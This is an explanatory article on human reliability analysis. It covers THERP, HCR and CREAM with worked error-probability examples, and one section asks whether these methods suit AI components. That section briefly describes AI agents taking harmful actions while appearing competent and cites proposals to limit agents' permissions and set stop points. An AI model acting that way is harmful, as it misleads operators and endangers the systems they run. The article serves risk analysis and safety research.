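# Human reliability analysis as a precedent for modeling AI components

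## What human reliability analysis is

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to make errors in hazardous work, such as running a nuclear reactor or flying an airliner. Alan Swain, a founder of the field, defined it as "any method by which human reliability is estimated", and *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) still uses that definition. Most analysts do HRA to supply the part of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that concerns people. A PRA is a model that combines the probabilities of many separate failures into the probability of an accident. Analysts use it to answer three questions, which *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) takes from the US nuclear regulator: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are.

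The methods developed in the nuclear industry and have since spread to transport, chemical processing and defense. Some researchers now propose applying them, or at least the analytical approach behind them, to AI components.

### A risk model with a person in it

Risk analysts draw event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from something going wrong and branches forward through the successes and failures that could follow, including the actions of operators. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works back, through AND and OR gates, to the combinations of failures that could produce it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes both as ways of splitting a rare catastrophe into smaller events whose probabilities an analyst can estimate.

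Suppose a plant's main cooling pump fails once in ten years on average, and the control-room crew has to start a backup pump by hand. Say the crew fails to do so 2 times in 100, and the backup, once started, breaks down 5 times in 1,000. (The numbers are illustrative.) The event tree has three paths.

| After the main pump fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| The crew starts the backup and it runs | 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.995 | 0.0975 |
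| The crew starts the backup and it breaks down | 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| The crew does not start the backup | 0.1 × 0.02 | 0.0020 |

The plant loses cooling on the last two paths, so the accident frequency is 0.0025 per year, or about once in 400 years. Crew failures account for four fifths of that. A perfect backup pump would reduce the frequency to 0.0020, while halving the crew's failure rate would reduce it to 0.0015. Leaving the crew out of the analysis amounts to assuming that it always acts, and would give 0.0005, a fifth of the full estimate.

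### The terms and the usual steps

In the example, "the crew does not start the backup" is a human failure event (HFE), which is the failure of a required human action as represented in a risk model. Its human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person or crew fails at a defined task under defined conditions, is 0.02.

The conditions matter a great deal. Most methods start from a nominal HEP, a default rate for that sort of task, and then adjust it for performance-shaping factors (PSFs), which are conditions such as stress, poor procedures or a confusing display. Ronald Boring, a longtime HRA researcher, gives the common form in *Human Reliability Analysis in Cognitive Engineering and System Design*:

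HEP = nominal HEP × PSF

A factor above 1 makes failure more likely, and one below 1 makes it less likely. If the alarms in the example were badly laid out, and the analyst judged that this made the crew five times as likely to err, the HEP would rise from 0.02 to 0.10 and the accident frequency to about 0.01 a year, or once a century. Methods differ in how many factors they include. Boring found one method with three factors and another with fifty.

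Swain also distinguished errors of omission from errors of commission. An error of omission is a failure to do something required, like leaving the backup pump off. An error of commission is a wrong action that makes the situation worse, as when an operator misreads a gauge and shuts down a pump that was working. Omissions are easier to put into a risk model because the analyst already has a list of required actions and can attach a failure to each one, but has no list of all the wrong things a crew might do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, acknowledged in 2005 that the human errors included in most plant models were omissions, and recommended that future analyses look for important commissions too.

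That recommendation comes from the NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, which also sets out the usual order of work:

1. Identify the human actions that matter. Some come before any accident, as when a technician leaves a valve shut after a test. Others come during it, like starting the backup pump.
2. Describe the context, meaning what the crew can see, how much time it has, and what its procedures and training tell it to do. Then enter each HFE in the model next to the equipment it affects.
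3. Quantify. Analysts often begin with a deliberately pessimistic value, and the NRC advises against going below 0.1 for an action taken during an accident. They then study in detail only the events that turn out to matter.
4. Account for links between errors, and for the chance that someone catches them.

The last step, recovery, is the detection and correction of an error before it does harm. It can change the answer as much as any other step. If a supervisor would notice nine times out of ten that the backup pump is off, the effective HEP drops from 0.02 to 0.002. But the supervisor may be reading the same misleading display as the crew. Analysts use the term dependence for the degree to which failure at one action makes failure at the next more likely. If the supervisor catches only half of the lapses because of the display, the effective HEP is 0.01 instead of 0.002.

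In *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*, a history written for the NRC, Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009) count it as bad practice to assess people while "sitting in an office", without operators, trainers and engineers to explain what the situation would look like from the control room. Still, the results depend heavily on who does the analysis. The NRC gave the lack of consistency among practitioners as a reason for writing its guidance.

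### How people got into risk models

Until the 1970s, American regulators required each reactor design to survive a set of severe but "credible" accidents, rather than estimating how likely accidents were. For each accident, they assumed one further failure, in whichever component would make the outcome worst. This approach left gaps. A chain of several ordinary failures might be more likely than the single dramatic failure the regulators considered, and the chance of a rare accident happening somewhere would grow as more reactors came into operation.

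The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, commissioned the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975 and which is often cited by its report number, WASH-1400. It was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees on a complex engineered system. The study concentrated on hardware, but its analysts recognized that some accidents depended on what the operators did, such as whether they switched the emergency cooling to recirculation after a pipe break. According to Forester and colleagues, the analysts found no methods for estimating the probabilities of such actions and no experts willing to try. They supplied probabilities for a few cases anyway, each for the operators failing to do something. They also believed that operators, on the whole, did more good than harm.

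In 1978, a review commission under the physicist Harold Lewis criticized this part of the work for insufficient data, trouble in handling time scales, and uncertainty about how people really behave in an accident. It also objected that the study had ignored the possibility that operators might rescue the situation, an omission that would tend to make the estimated risk too high.

Six months later, in March 1979, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Maintenance staff had earlier disabled the emergency pumps that should have fed water to the steam generators. A relief valve then stuck open, and the panel light that operators relied on showed the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The crew misunderstood the state of the reactor and shut off the water being injected into it. This was an error of commission, which a model built from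 questions of the form "do the operators fail to...?" could not represent. Forester and colleagues find the same pattern at Chernobyl and in the 1982 crash of an Air Florida jet in Washington. In each case, equipment was in an unfamiliar state, and people did not understand that state and discounted evidence.

The accident changed plants as well as models. Operators got new emergency procedures based on symptoms such as pressure and water level, so they no longer had to diagnose the event first. They also got redesigned control rooms and more simulator training. Because plants added backup equipment too, a growing share of the remaining risk came from human actions that could still defeat that equipment.

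People often justify HRA by the share of accidents that human error causes, but that share depends on what counts as human error. The nuclear industry's institute attributed 51% of 180 significant events in 1983 and 1984 to human performance. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel replied that many of the others came from faulty design or manufacture, which are also human work. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, report a range of 50% to 90% across industries and add that the label "human error" tends to hide the deeper reasons why a system failed. A share that varies this much is of little use to a risk analyst, who needs the probability of one action in one situation.

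Reviewers usually sort the methods that followed into generations. The first, led by THERP, treats an operator's task much like a series of parts that can each fail. The second dates from the 1990s and tries to model how people think and what situations mislead them. *KRAIL* (2024), a proposal for assisting HRA with language models, places the NRC's recent IDHEAS family in a third generation. The IDHEAS version for assessing events breaks a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. The generations are not sharply defined. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) puts SPAR-H in the second, while Forester and colleagues describe it as similar to THERP. *TEAM-SimHRA* also argues that every generation still models a single operator with a single error probability, and so cannot represent well a crew whose junior members keep their doubts to themselves.

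### Why HRA might suit AI components

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behavior from training on data, such as an image classifier or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to respond to text with more text). An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps and can use software tools, for example to look things up, run programs, keep notes, and change files or settings. When a plant or hospital uses a learned component or an agent, the risk analyst has to assign a probability to its branch of the tree.

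The case for borrowing from HRA begins with the fact that AI components do not wear out. Engineers estimate a pump's failure rate from the record of many similar pumps, whose parts corrode and crack, but a trained model with fixed parameters has nothing that corrodes. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) does describe models as "aging", using the example of a program that judges the mood of social media posts and gets worse as slang changes. That decline comes from a change in the world around the program, so the example supports the view that failure depends on context.

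HRA was built to handle context. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim about an AI system means nothing until someone has specified the conditions of use, defined failure and gathered evidence under those conditions. That is close to the definition of an HEP. They describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. No single part appears to have broken, but the technician does the wrong thing to the machine. A failed pump usually just stops, whereas an AI agent, like a human operator, can take a harmful action while appearing competent. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, including permitted tools, forbidden actions and points at which to stop and ask. But they do not consider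 the agent a moral subject, and they think it should have the permissions of an untrusted software account.

Classical PRA assumes that analysts can list in advance the ways a component fails. Jackson and colleagues judge this a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings and can produce errors that look like correct answers. Analysts in 1975 were in a similar position with human operators, and their successors developed HRA in response. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also draws on nuclear PRA, for the principle that a reliable system should fail in predictable ways, but acknowledges that reactors and language-model agents differ substantially.

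### The doubt that the likeness is superficial

Doubters reply that an AI component resembles a person only outwardly. HRA's factors describe human limits such as stress, fatigue and narrowed attention. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points out that a language model does not tire, get tunnel vision in an emergency or grow used to bad practice over months of routine. The paper treats this difference as an advantage. If a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI assistant catches 70%, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 6%. But if the two fail for different reasons, there is no obvious reason to expect error rates and multipliers from studies of people to describe the AI.

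AI components also have their own weaknesses. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) notes that AI-based systems sometimes fail after small changes in a scenario that one would not expect to trouble a trained operator. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates the probability of joint failure. Failures within a human crew can also be dependent, but its members are not copies of each other as these agents are.

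Bye, who works at the Halden research project on people and technology in nuclear plants, thinks the answer depends on the type of component. He says many machine-learning algorithms give the same output for the same input, so analysts can largely treat them as ordinary software. He puts language models in another class because they can invent things. He adds that an AI engineer may be pleased with 94% correct answers, while people in nuclear process control talk about failure rates around one in a million.

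Skogstad and colleagues worry that models with billions of opaque parameters may introduce types of error nobody has foreseen, and that any analysis of a system that keeps learning will soon be out of date. They considered placing AI among the teamwork factors, as another member of the crew, but remarked in 2024 that treating it more like a person than software "seems like science fiction at the moment". Two years later, Pan and colleagues recommended operating procedures for agents. The job has changed quickly, but that doesn't mean agents err the way people do.

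So the doubt applies mostly to HRA's numbers and its lists of conditions. It applies less to the sequence of steps, since an analyst can identify the failure, describe its context, quantify the failure and look for links whether the component is a person or a program. Bye raises the harder problem of whether analysts can assess the AI part by itself at all, or only the human and the AI together as one system.

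## THERP: adding up the errors in a task (to 1983)

The oldest HRA method still in use came out of work on nuclear weapons. Sandia, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, had to estimate how likely a weapon was to fail, which depended partly on the people who assembled and handled it. *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) dates Sandia's first estimate of the human contribution to about ten years earlier. By 1963, the procedure had a mathematical form and a name, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

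### From weapons to reactors

*Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces the method's public debut to a symposium that Swain led at a Human Factors Society meeting in New York in November 1962. The proceedings, *Human Error Quantification* (Swain, Altman and Rook, 1963), include a paper by Swain's Sandia colleague L. W. Rook on how human error degrades a system. Swain credited Rook with the approach. Rook had applied it to industrial production, and Swain extended it to military tasks in the field.

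The 1963 monograph sets out five steps: define the system failure of interest, list the human operations related to it, predict an error rate for each, work out how the errors affect the system, and recommend changes and recalculate. Swain saw nothing basically new in this, since reliability engineers already did the same for hardware.

Swain illustrated the third step with a radio operator who reads a five-digit number off a typed form and speaks it to a pilot. A data store from the American Institute for Research listed a success probability for each feature of the act. For reading, the probabilities were 0.9992 for the length of the number, 0.9999 for clear print and 0.9994 for type size, which multiply to 0.9985. Three similar figures for speaking multiply to 0.9994. Multiplying the two results gives 0.9979, so the operator gets the number wrong about 2 times in 1,000.

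Swain then added a second operator to monitor the first. If the two erred independently, an error would get past both only 4 times in a million. Swain rejected that figure because people who check a colleague's work tend to assume it is right. Studies of factory inspectors suggested that a monitor misses about 15% of errors, which gives 0.002 × 0.15 = 0.0003, or 300 times in a million.

Many errors do no harm, so Swain also weighted each one by its consequences. Let P be the probability of an error in one operation, F the probability that the error causes a system failure, and n the number of operations. The probability of at least one failure is then

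Q = 1 − (1 − F × P)ⁿ

Suppose the radio operator sends 100 numbers at an error rate of 0.002, and half of all wrong numbers ruin a mission. (The 100 and the half are illustrative.) Then Q = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095. Swain ranked errors by Q when deciding what to fix, so a frequent but harmless slip would come low on the list. The formula treats the operations as independent. Swain admitted that analysts often assume independence when they know it is false, because the answer is close enough for the purpose. Sandia claimed that its human reliability studies were accurate only to within a factor of five.

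In 1969 Swain discussed nuclear power applications with Jens Rasmussen of the Risø laboratory, and Boring reports that Swain used THERP in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. This seems to conflict with the account of Forester and colleagues, who write that the study's analysts found no method that covered operators' actions in accidents. But the study did contain a table of general human error rates. Swain and Henry Guttmann, also of Sandia, set out to expand the study's treatment of human error into a handbook. They had been working on it for two years when Swain (1978) reported, in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, that it was half complete. The summary defines the quantity they wanted to tabulate as the number of errors of a given type divided by the number of opportunities for that error.

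The draft, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), covers the routine work of a plant in detail, with chapters on meters, alarms, hand switches, valves, written procedures and inspection rounds. The NRC published the 699-page final version in 1983. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) condenses the method into a sequence for analysts to follow and includes one example worked from start to finish.

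### One task, worked through

The example begins with a small leak in a reactor's cooling system. Pumps make up the loss with water from a storage tank. At least an hour and a half into the accident, the tank runs low, and an operator must switch the pumps to the sump, the low point of the reactor building where leaked water collects. Bell and Swain list 27 possible errors for the control room operators alone, and the four that could make this step fail are enough to show the method.

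In the **task analysis**, the analyst goes through the procedure with someone who knows it until the analyst could do the job, or at least follow an operator doing it. This clarifies the written text. At the plant in the example, "verify" that a valve is open meant to check it and open it if it was shut. The analyst then breaks the procedure into small units of action, lists the likely errors for each, and rules some out, such as choosing the wrong valve in a stairwell that has only one.

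When switching to the sump, the operator could skip the instruction to watch the tank, misread the level meter, pick the wrong valve switches on the panel, or turn the right ones the wrong way.

**The event tree.** THERP's own form of event tree starts at the top of the page and forks at every possible error, with success on the left and failure on the right. In this example, any one of the four errors means the operator has not switched the water supply, so the tree stops at each failure and only the success branch continues to the next fork.

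The analyst looks up a nominal HEP for each error in the handbook's tables. Most of these numbers are extrapolated from similar tasks in other industries. Each entry has a median HEP and an error factor. Dividing the median by the error factor gives the low end of a range, and multiplying gives the high end. The range is meant to span the 5th to the 95th percentile, so an HEP of 0.003 with an error factor of 3 runs from 0.001 to 0.009. These ranges come from judgment and are not statistical confidence limits.

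**Stress and skill.** The values in the tables assume normal operation, ordinary clothing and staff with at least six months in the job. An emergency counts as moderately high stress. For experienced staff, that doubles the HEP of a step-by-step action, such as turning a switch, and quintuples the HEP of a "dynamic" task, which involves following something as it changes, such as the falling level in the tank. Novices have separate, higher values.

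| Possible error | Nominal HEP (error factor) | Stress multiplier | Adjusted HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the step (long procedure, no boxes to tick) | 0.01 (3) | 2 | 0.02 |
| Misreads the level on an analog meter | 0.003 (3) | 5 | 0.015 |
| Picks the wrong switches from a clearly grouped set | 0.001 (3) | 2 | 0.002 |
| Turns the switches the wrong way | 0.001 (10) | 2 | 0.002 |

The last nominal value is the top of the handbook's range. The range's central value is 0.0001, but Bell and Swain used the higher figure to keep the error in their tree.

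**Total failure probability.** The calculation here treats the four errors as independent, meaning that getting one step right or wrong does not change the odds at the next. It also assumes a single operator working alone. The probability of getting everything right is the product of the four successes:

0.98 × 0.985 × 0.998 × 0.998 = 0.9614

The probability of failure is therefore 1 − 0.9614 = 0.0386. The same figure comes from adding up the four places where the tree can end in failure:

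- skips the step: 0.02
- remembers, but misreads the meter: 0.98 × 0.015 = 0.0147
- reads correctly, but picks the wrong switches: 0.98 × 0.985 × 0.002 = 0.0019
- picks the right switches, but turns them the wrong way: 0.98 × 0.985 × 0.998 × 0.002 = 0.0019

Adding the adjusted HEPs gives 0.039, which is nearly the same because they are all small. With the nominal values, the failure probability would be 1 − (0.99 × 0.997 × 0.999 × 0.999) = 0.0149, so stress accounts for more than half of the total.

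**Dependence.** In the full example, a colleague is also in the control room but is busy on the telephone, directing a junior operator who is moving valves elsewhere in the plant. Bell and Swain judged that this colleague would mostly trust the first operator and catch about half of the errors. They called this high dependence, the fourth of five levels that run from zero to complete. The HEP for the skipped step falls from 0.02 to 0.0102. If they had assumed the two operators were independent, it would have fallen to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, about 25 times lower than 0.0102.

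**Recovery.** An alarm sounds when the tank reaches the level at which the operator should act. Bell and Swain assumed that ten alarms would be going at that point in the accident, and for that case the handbook puts the chance of missing any one of them at 0.05. For the lone operator, the alarm rescues 95% of the cases in which the step was skipped. The prompted operator does not need the meter but still has to work the switches:

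0.02 × 0.95 × 0.998 × 0.998 = 0.0189

Adding this to the earlier 0.9614 gives a success probability of 0.9804 and a failure probability of 0.0196. The plant's risk model uses 0.0196 as the HEP for failing to switch the water supply. Analysts usually consider recovery only at this late stage, and only for accident sequences that still look important without it.

With the alarm in place, misreading the meter is the largest remaining contribution to the failure probability, at 0.0147. The handbook gives an error probability of 0.003 for reading an analog meter and 0.001 for a digital readout. The stress multiplier raises the digital figure to 0.005. Replacing the meter with a digital readout would therefore halve the task's failure probability, to 1 − (0.98 × 0.995 × 0.998 × 0.998 + 0.0189) = 0.0099.

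Bell and Swain did the same for all of the control room operators' tasks. The plant's system analysts judged that 9 of the 27 errors could cause system failure and 16 could not. The other two concerned cutting back the emergency water, as the crew at Three Mile Island had done, so the analysts set them aside for separate study. With a second operator in the room, the nine errors gave a failure probability of 0.082. Taking the alarm into account reduced this to 0.073. A digital pressure gauge and a clearer graph of the safe temperature range would reduce it to 0.042.

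### What the method takes for granted

Bell and Swain say that the analysis aims to treat human actions "as components in system operation". THERP divides a task into steps that a person can get right or wrong separately, treats each step as having a stable error rate under stated conditions, and calculates the reliability of the whole task from the reliability of its steps.

A machine is already divided into parts, but the analyst has to decide where one step of a task ends and the next begins, and that decision affects the answer. In another part of the example, the procedure tells the operator to adjust four valves. Operators regarded this as one task, so Bell and Swain counted one opportunity to forget it, with a nominal HEP of 0.01. Counting four separate opportunities would have made the probability of forgetting at least one valve 1 − 0.99⁴ = 0.039, almost four times as high.

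Unlike components, people can also notice and correct earlier errors as they work through a procedure. An operator who forgets to open a valve may see that the flow has not risen and go back. The event tree includes such corrections only where the analyst adds them as recovery.

These assumptions are most plausible for routine execution. A written procedure is already divided into steps, and most of them are common acts, such as reading a meter or turning a switch. People perform these acts thousands of times in many places, so it makes sense to count errors and divide by opportunities. An error in one step often affects only that step.

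Diagnosis is different because there is no list of steps to put into a tree when several alarms sound at once and the crew has to work out what has happened to the plant. Crews rarely face the same problem twice, so there are few opportunities to count when estimating an error probability. A wrong diagnosis also affects everything afterward, because the crew may carry out the wrong procedure without a single slip. Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of the handbook's HEPs apply to following rules and that there was little information on errors of thought. In their own example, the system analysts assumed that the crew had already diagnosed the leak correctly and completed its immediate response.

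For diagnosis, the handbook therefore replaces decomposition with a curve that gives the probability that the crew has still not recognized and diagnosed the event. This probability falls with the time since a compelling sign that something was wrong, which is the only input the analyst needs to start with. The curve describes the whole control room crew, whereas the handbook's other models describe individuals. Where a plant had clear rules for a particular emergency and rehearsed them well, Bell and Swain thought that the initial indecision might disappear, and the analyst's main job would be to judge the rehearsals.

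The crew fails if it does not diagnose the leak, or if it does but then makes an error in carrying out the response. If the curve gives an illustrative probability of 0.01 that the crew fails to diagnose the leak in the time available, and the probability of an error in the response is the 0.0196 from the example, the total probability of failure is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0196 = 0.0294. The curve does not model why a crew might be confused or what it would do while confused, so it is a much cruder model than the one for reading a meter.

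The method also leaves out sabotage, because it covers only people who mean well. It includes errors of commission such as picking the wrong switch, but analysts seldom ask which switch the operator would turn instead or what that would do to the plant. Bell and Swain admit that nobody had validated the models in the strictest sense.

### Why it lasted

In 1963 Swain defended the use of doubtful numbers on the grounds that, without them, engineers with no training in human performance would make up their own, or reliability equations would go on assuming, as most did, that people never fail. That argument still applied to nuclear plants twenty years later, and the handbook offered a number for almost every ordinary action in a control room. The results fit directly into fault trees and event trees. Bell and Swain told analysts to record the table and item behind each HEP, and the reason for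 any change, so that someone else could retrace the analysis and dispute a particular step.

Boring wrote in 2012 that THERP was still the best known and most widely used HRA method, and that every later method either refined it or tried to fix its perceived shortcomings. Its direct descendants include a simplified version that Swain produced in 1987 and SPAR-H, which the NRC published in 2005. According to Boring, THERP also introduced HFEs, PSFs, dependence and recovery to HRA.

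THERP's tables have aged less well than its vocabulary. Only one of the eight entries in the table for checking whether a display looks normal covers digital indicators, because the table describes the control rooms of 1983. Swain told Boring in 2008 that the tables "were not written in stone". He had expected others to replace the numbers as better data came in, and was disappointed that so little arrived.

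## Models of time, thinking and control (1984 to 1998)

THERP's diagnosis curve came from expert consensus, with no measurements behind it. The Idaho National Laboratory report *Simulation and Non Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches* calls its numbers "highly speculative". From 1984 on, several researchers tried to put the analysis of diagnosis and decision-making on a firmer basis, first by timing crews and then by modeling how much control a crew has over its situation.

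### Thinking measured by the clock

G. W. Hannaman and two colleagues produced the Human Cognitive Reliability correlation (HCR) in 1984 for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of American power companies. It gives the probability that a crew will not respond in time.

HCR borrows a distinction from Jens Rasmussen. In skill-based behavior, a person carries out a practiced routine almost without thinking. In rule-based behavior, the person recognizes a familiar situation and applies a known rule or procedure. Knowledge-based behavior is what remains when no rule fits and the person has to reason from an understanding of the system. HCR assumes that the more thought a task takes, the more slowly the chance of non-response falls with time. The formula is a Weibull curve, a flexible shape that engineers also use for the lifetimes of parts:

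P = exp(−[(t/T − γ) / η]^β)

Here t is the time available, T is the median time crews take to respond, and γ, η and β are constants that depend on the type of behavior. The analyst first adjusts T for the operators' experience, their stress and the quality of the displays.

In one of Hannaman's examples, a reactor fails to shut itself down and the crew has to shut it down by hand. The median response takes 25 seconds, and stress adds 28%, so T is 32 seconds. The crew has 79 seconds before the pressure gets too high, so t/T is 2.47. Hannaman treated the action as skill-based because crews rehearse it often. The other two rows use the same times with the other classifications.

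| Type of behavior | γ | η | β | Probability of no response in 79 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 | 0.003 |
| Rule-based | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 | 0.13 |

The analyst's choice of row can therefore change the answer by a factor of about 40. The result is also sensitive to the median time, T. Without the allowance for stress, the skill-based probability would be 0.0002, so a 28% increase in T multiplies that probability by 17.

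EPRI then tested the model in simulators. In its Operator Reliability Experiments, researchers timed several crews at each of eight plants, using 14 accident scenarios for pressurized-water reactors and 16 for boiling-water reactors. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) reports that the results did not support separate curves for skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behavior, or the adjustments for experience, stress and display quality. The NRC concluded that the original HCR model was "not defensible".

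What did help to explain the variation between crews was how the alarms and readings related in time to the action they called for. A crew might have to act as soon as an alarm sounded, for example, or before a temperature reached a limit. EPRI kept the ratio of times but replaced the Weibull curves with a lognormal one:

P = 1 − Φ(ln(t/T) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ measures how widely crews differ in their response times. For manual shutdown of a pressurized-water reactor, the measured median was 16 seconds. For actions that directly follow an alarm or a reading, the average σ at such plants was 0.57. If manual shutdown belongs in that group, a 79-second window gives a probability of 0.0025, close to Hannaman's 0.003. The agreement is largely luck, since the median had halved and the curve had changed. It also depends heavily on σ, which ran from 0.26 to 0.88 (the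 5th and 95th percentiles) within that group of actions. The low value gives a probability below one in a billion, and the high value 0.035.

EPRI therefore advised plants to time their own crews or, if they could not, to ask operators for estimates. It also offered a different method for actions with long time windows, where extrapolating the curve could be far too optimistic. The NRC noted that the data behind the lognormal shape were proprietary, so outsiders could not check the fit.

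The revised formula still covers only crews that respond too late. Analysts add a separate probability for slips in carrying out the response, but the method assumes that a crew with enough time will reach the right diagnosis. It therefore leaves out errors like the one at Three Mile Island, where the crew responded by shutting off the water.

### The dispute of 1990

In 1990, the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* published two consecutive assessments of the field. In "Human reliability analysis: Where shouldst thou turn?", Ed Dougherty, a risk analyst at the contractor SAIC, argued that existing methods had no real model of cognition. He called them the first generation and asked for a second.

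In "Human reliability analysis: Need, status, trends and limitations", Swain conceded much of this, listing scarce data, poor agreement among expert judges, little proof of accuracy and, in some methods, too little psychological realism. But he had defended the use of doubtful numbers since 1963, and he saw these problems as reasons to improve the methods while continuing to use them. Psychological realism was also only one of the problems, and a better theory of thinking would not by itself supply the missing data.

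Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, objected that THERP has no rule for when to stop dividing a task into smaller steps, and so does not define the unit whose reliability it measures. He argued that time curves have the opposite fault, because an analyst can use one without studying the task at all, and called them "virtually impervious to context".

He also had technical complaints about the curves. When a crew has more than three to five times the median response time, the estimated failure probability becomes absurdly small. Analysts dealt with this by setting a minimum, such as 0.00001, or by ignoring any time beyond an hour or two. The curves also need a starting time. In the accident that Bell and Swain analyzed, operators know from training that the water tank will run low, so they are waiting for the alarm. Starting the clock when the alarm sounds ignores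 their preparation, and starting it when the pipe breaks includes an hour or more when there is nothing to do.

Dougherty accepted part of the older approach. In a plant run by written procedures, he thought Swain was "fundamentally correct" to begin by analyzing the procedure. But he also wanted a way to find the situations in which a competent crew would form a wrong belief and act on it.

The NRC was already sponsoring work on this. *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance* (Woods, Pople and Roth, 1990) describes a computer simulation of operators' thinking. Still, there had been few attempts at a second generation of methods when Dougherty returned to the subject in *Human errors of commission revisited* (1997), an evaluation of ATHEANA, the NRC's new method for finding situations that mislead crews. He reported that some practitioners had come to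 doubt that anyone could quantify human reliability at all.

### CREAM and the four control modes

Erik Hollnagel published the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) in 1998. He had objected that existing methods modeled people the way engineers model equipment, only with wider uncertainty. CREAM instead starts from the situation people are in. Its central idea is that people fail more often when they have less control over what they do next, and that their control depends largely on the conditions around them.

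Hollnagel distinguished four degrees of control and gave each a range for the HEP. *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability* (Bedford and Bayley, 2008) lists them as follows.

| Control mode | How people choose the next action | Range for the HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Almost at random, often because the situation is changing too fast to think | 0.1 to 1 |
| Opportunistic | By habit or by whatever stands out, with little planning | 0.01 to 0.5 |
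| Tactical | By following a known procedure, with some improvisation | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Strategic | With time to consider wider goals | 0.000005 to 0.01 |

In the basic method, the analyst rates nine "common performance conditions", CREAM's name for PSFs. Each rating indicates whether the condition improves reliability, reduces it or has no significant effect. The analyst adjusts some ratings for conditions that influence one another, counts the improvements and the reductions, and uses a chart to convert the two counts into a control mode.

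Suppose the crew from the THERP example has to switch its pumps to the sump at night, with ten alarms sounding. The crew is experienced and has a good procedure and plenty of time. The table gives illustrative ratings. Its last four columns list the weights that the extended method uses for observation, interpretation, planning and execution.

| Condition | Rating | Effect | Obs. | Int. | Plan. | Exec. |
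|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | Efficient | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Working conditions | Compatible | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Displays, controls and support | Tolerable | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procedures and plans | Appropriate | Improves | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Simultaneous goals | More than capacity | Reduces | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Available time | Adequate | Improves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
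| Time of day | Night | Reduces | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Training and experience | Adequate, high experience | Improves | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Crew collaboration | Efficient | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of the weights | | | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Three conditions improve reliability and two reduce it, which puts the crew in the tactical mode. The crew's HEP should therefore lie between 0.001 and 0.1. The range is wide because Hollnagel intended the basic method to screen for tasks that deserve closer study.

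In the extended method, the analyst assigns each step of the task to one of four cognitive functions (observation, interpretation, planning or execution), a scheme similar to the one the NRC later used in IDHEAS. The analyst then picks the most likely failure type for that function from a list of 13 and multiplies that type's nominal HEP by the weight for the function.

| Failure type | Nominal HEP | Weight | Adjusted HEP |
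|---|---|---|---|
| Does not make an observation | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.054 |
| Observes the wrong object | 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.0008 |
| Makes a faulty diagnosis | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Makes an inadequate plan | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.0075 |
| Misses an action | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.023 |
| Acts on the wrong object | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 0.0004 |

To switch the pumps, the crew has to notice the falling level and then operate the right switches. If the analyst decides that the most likely failures are missing the level and turning the wrong switches, the HEP for the task is 1 − (0.946 × 0.9996) = 0.054. If the analyst thinks the crew would more likely read the wrong meter than miss the reading, the HEP is 0.0012. The conditions are the same in both cases, so the factor of 47 between the estimates comes entirely from the choice of failure type.

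### What the numbers rest on

Putting context first improves on THERP, in which the analyst usually settles the steps before considering the conditions. But the basic method leaves out the task itself. As Bedford and Bayley point out, any two tasks with the same nine ratings get the same control mode and the same interval. In the example, reading a meter and diagnosing an unfamiliar accident would both get 0.001 to 0.1.

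They also ran all 31,104 combinations of ratings through both versions of CREAM to check whether the two agree. All 13 adjusted HEPs fell inside the basic method's interval in fewer than 1% of combinations, and on average about 70% of the HEPs did. The example is typical, with 10 of the 13 inside the tactical range, faulty diagnosis above it, and the two wrong-object errors below it.
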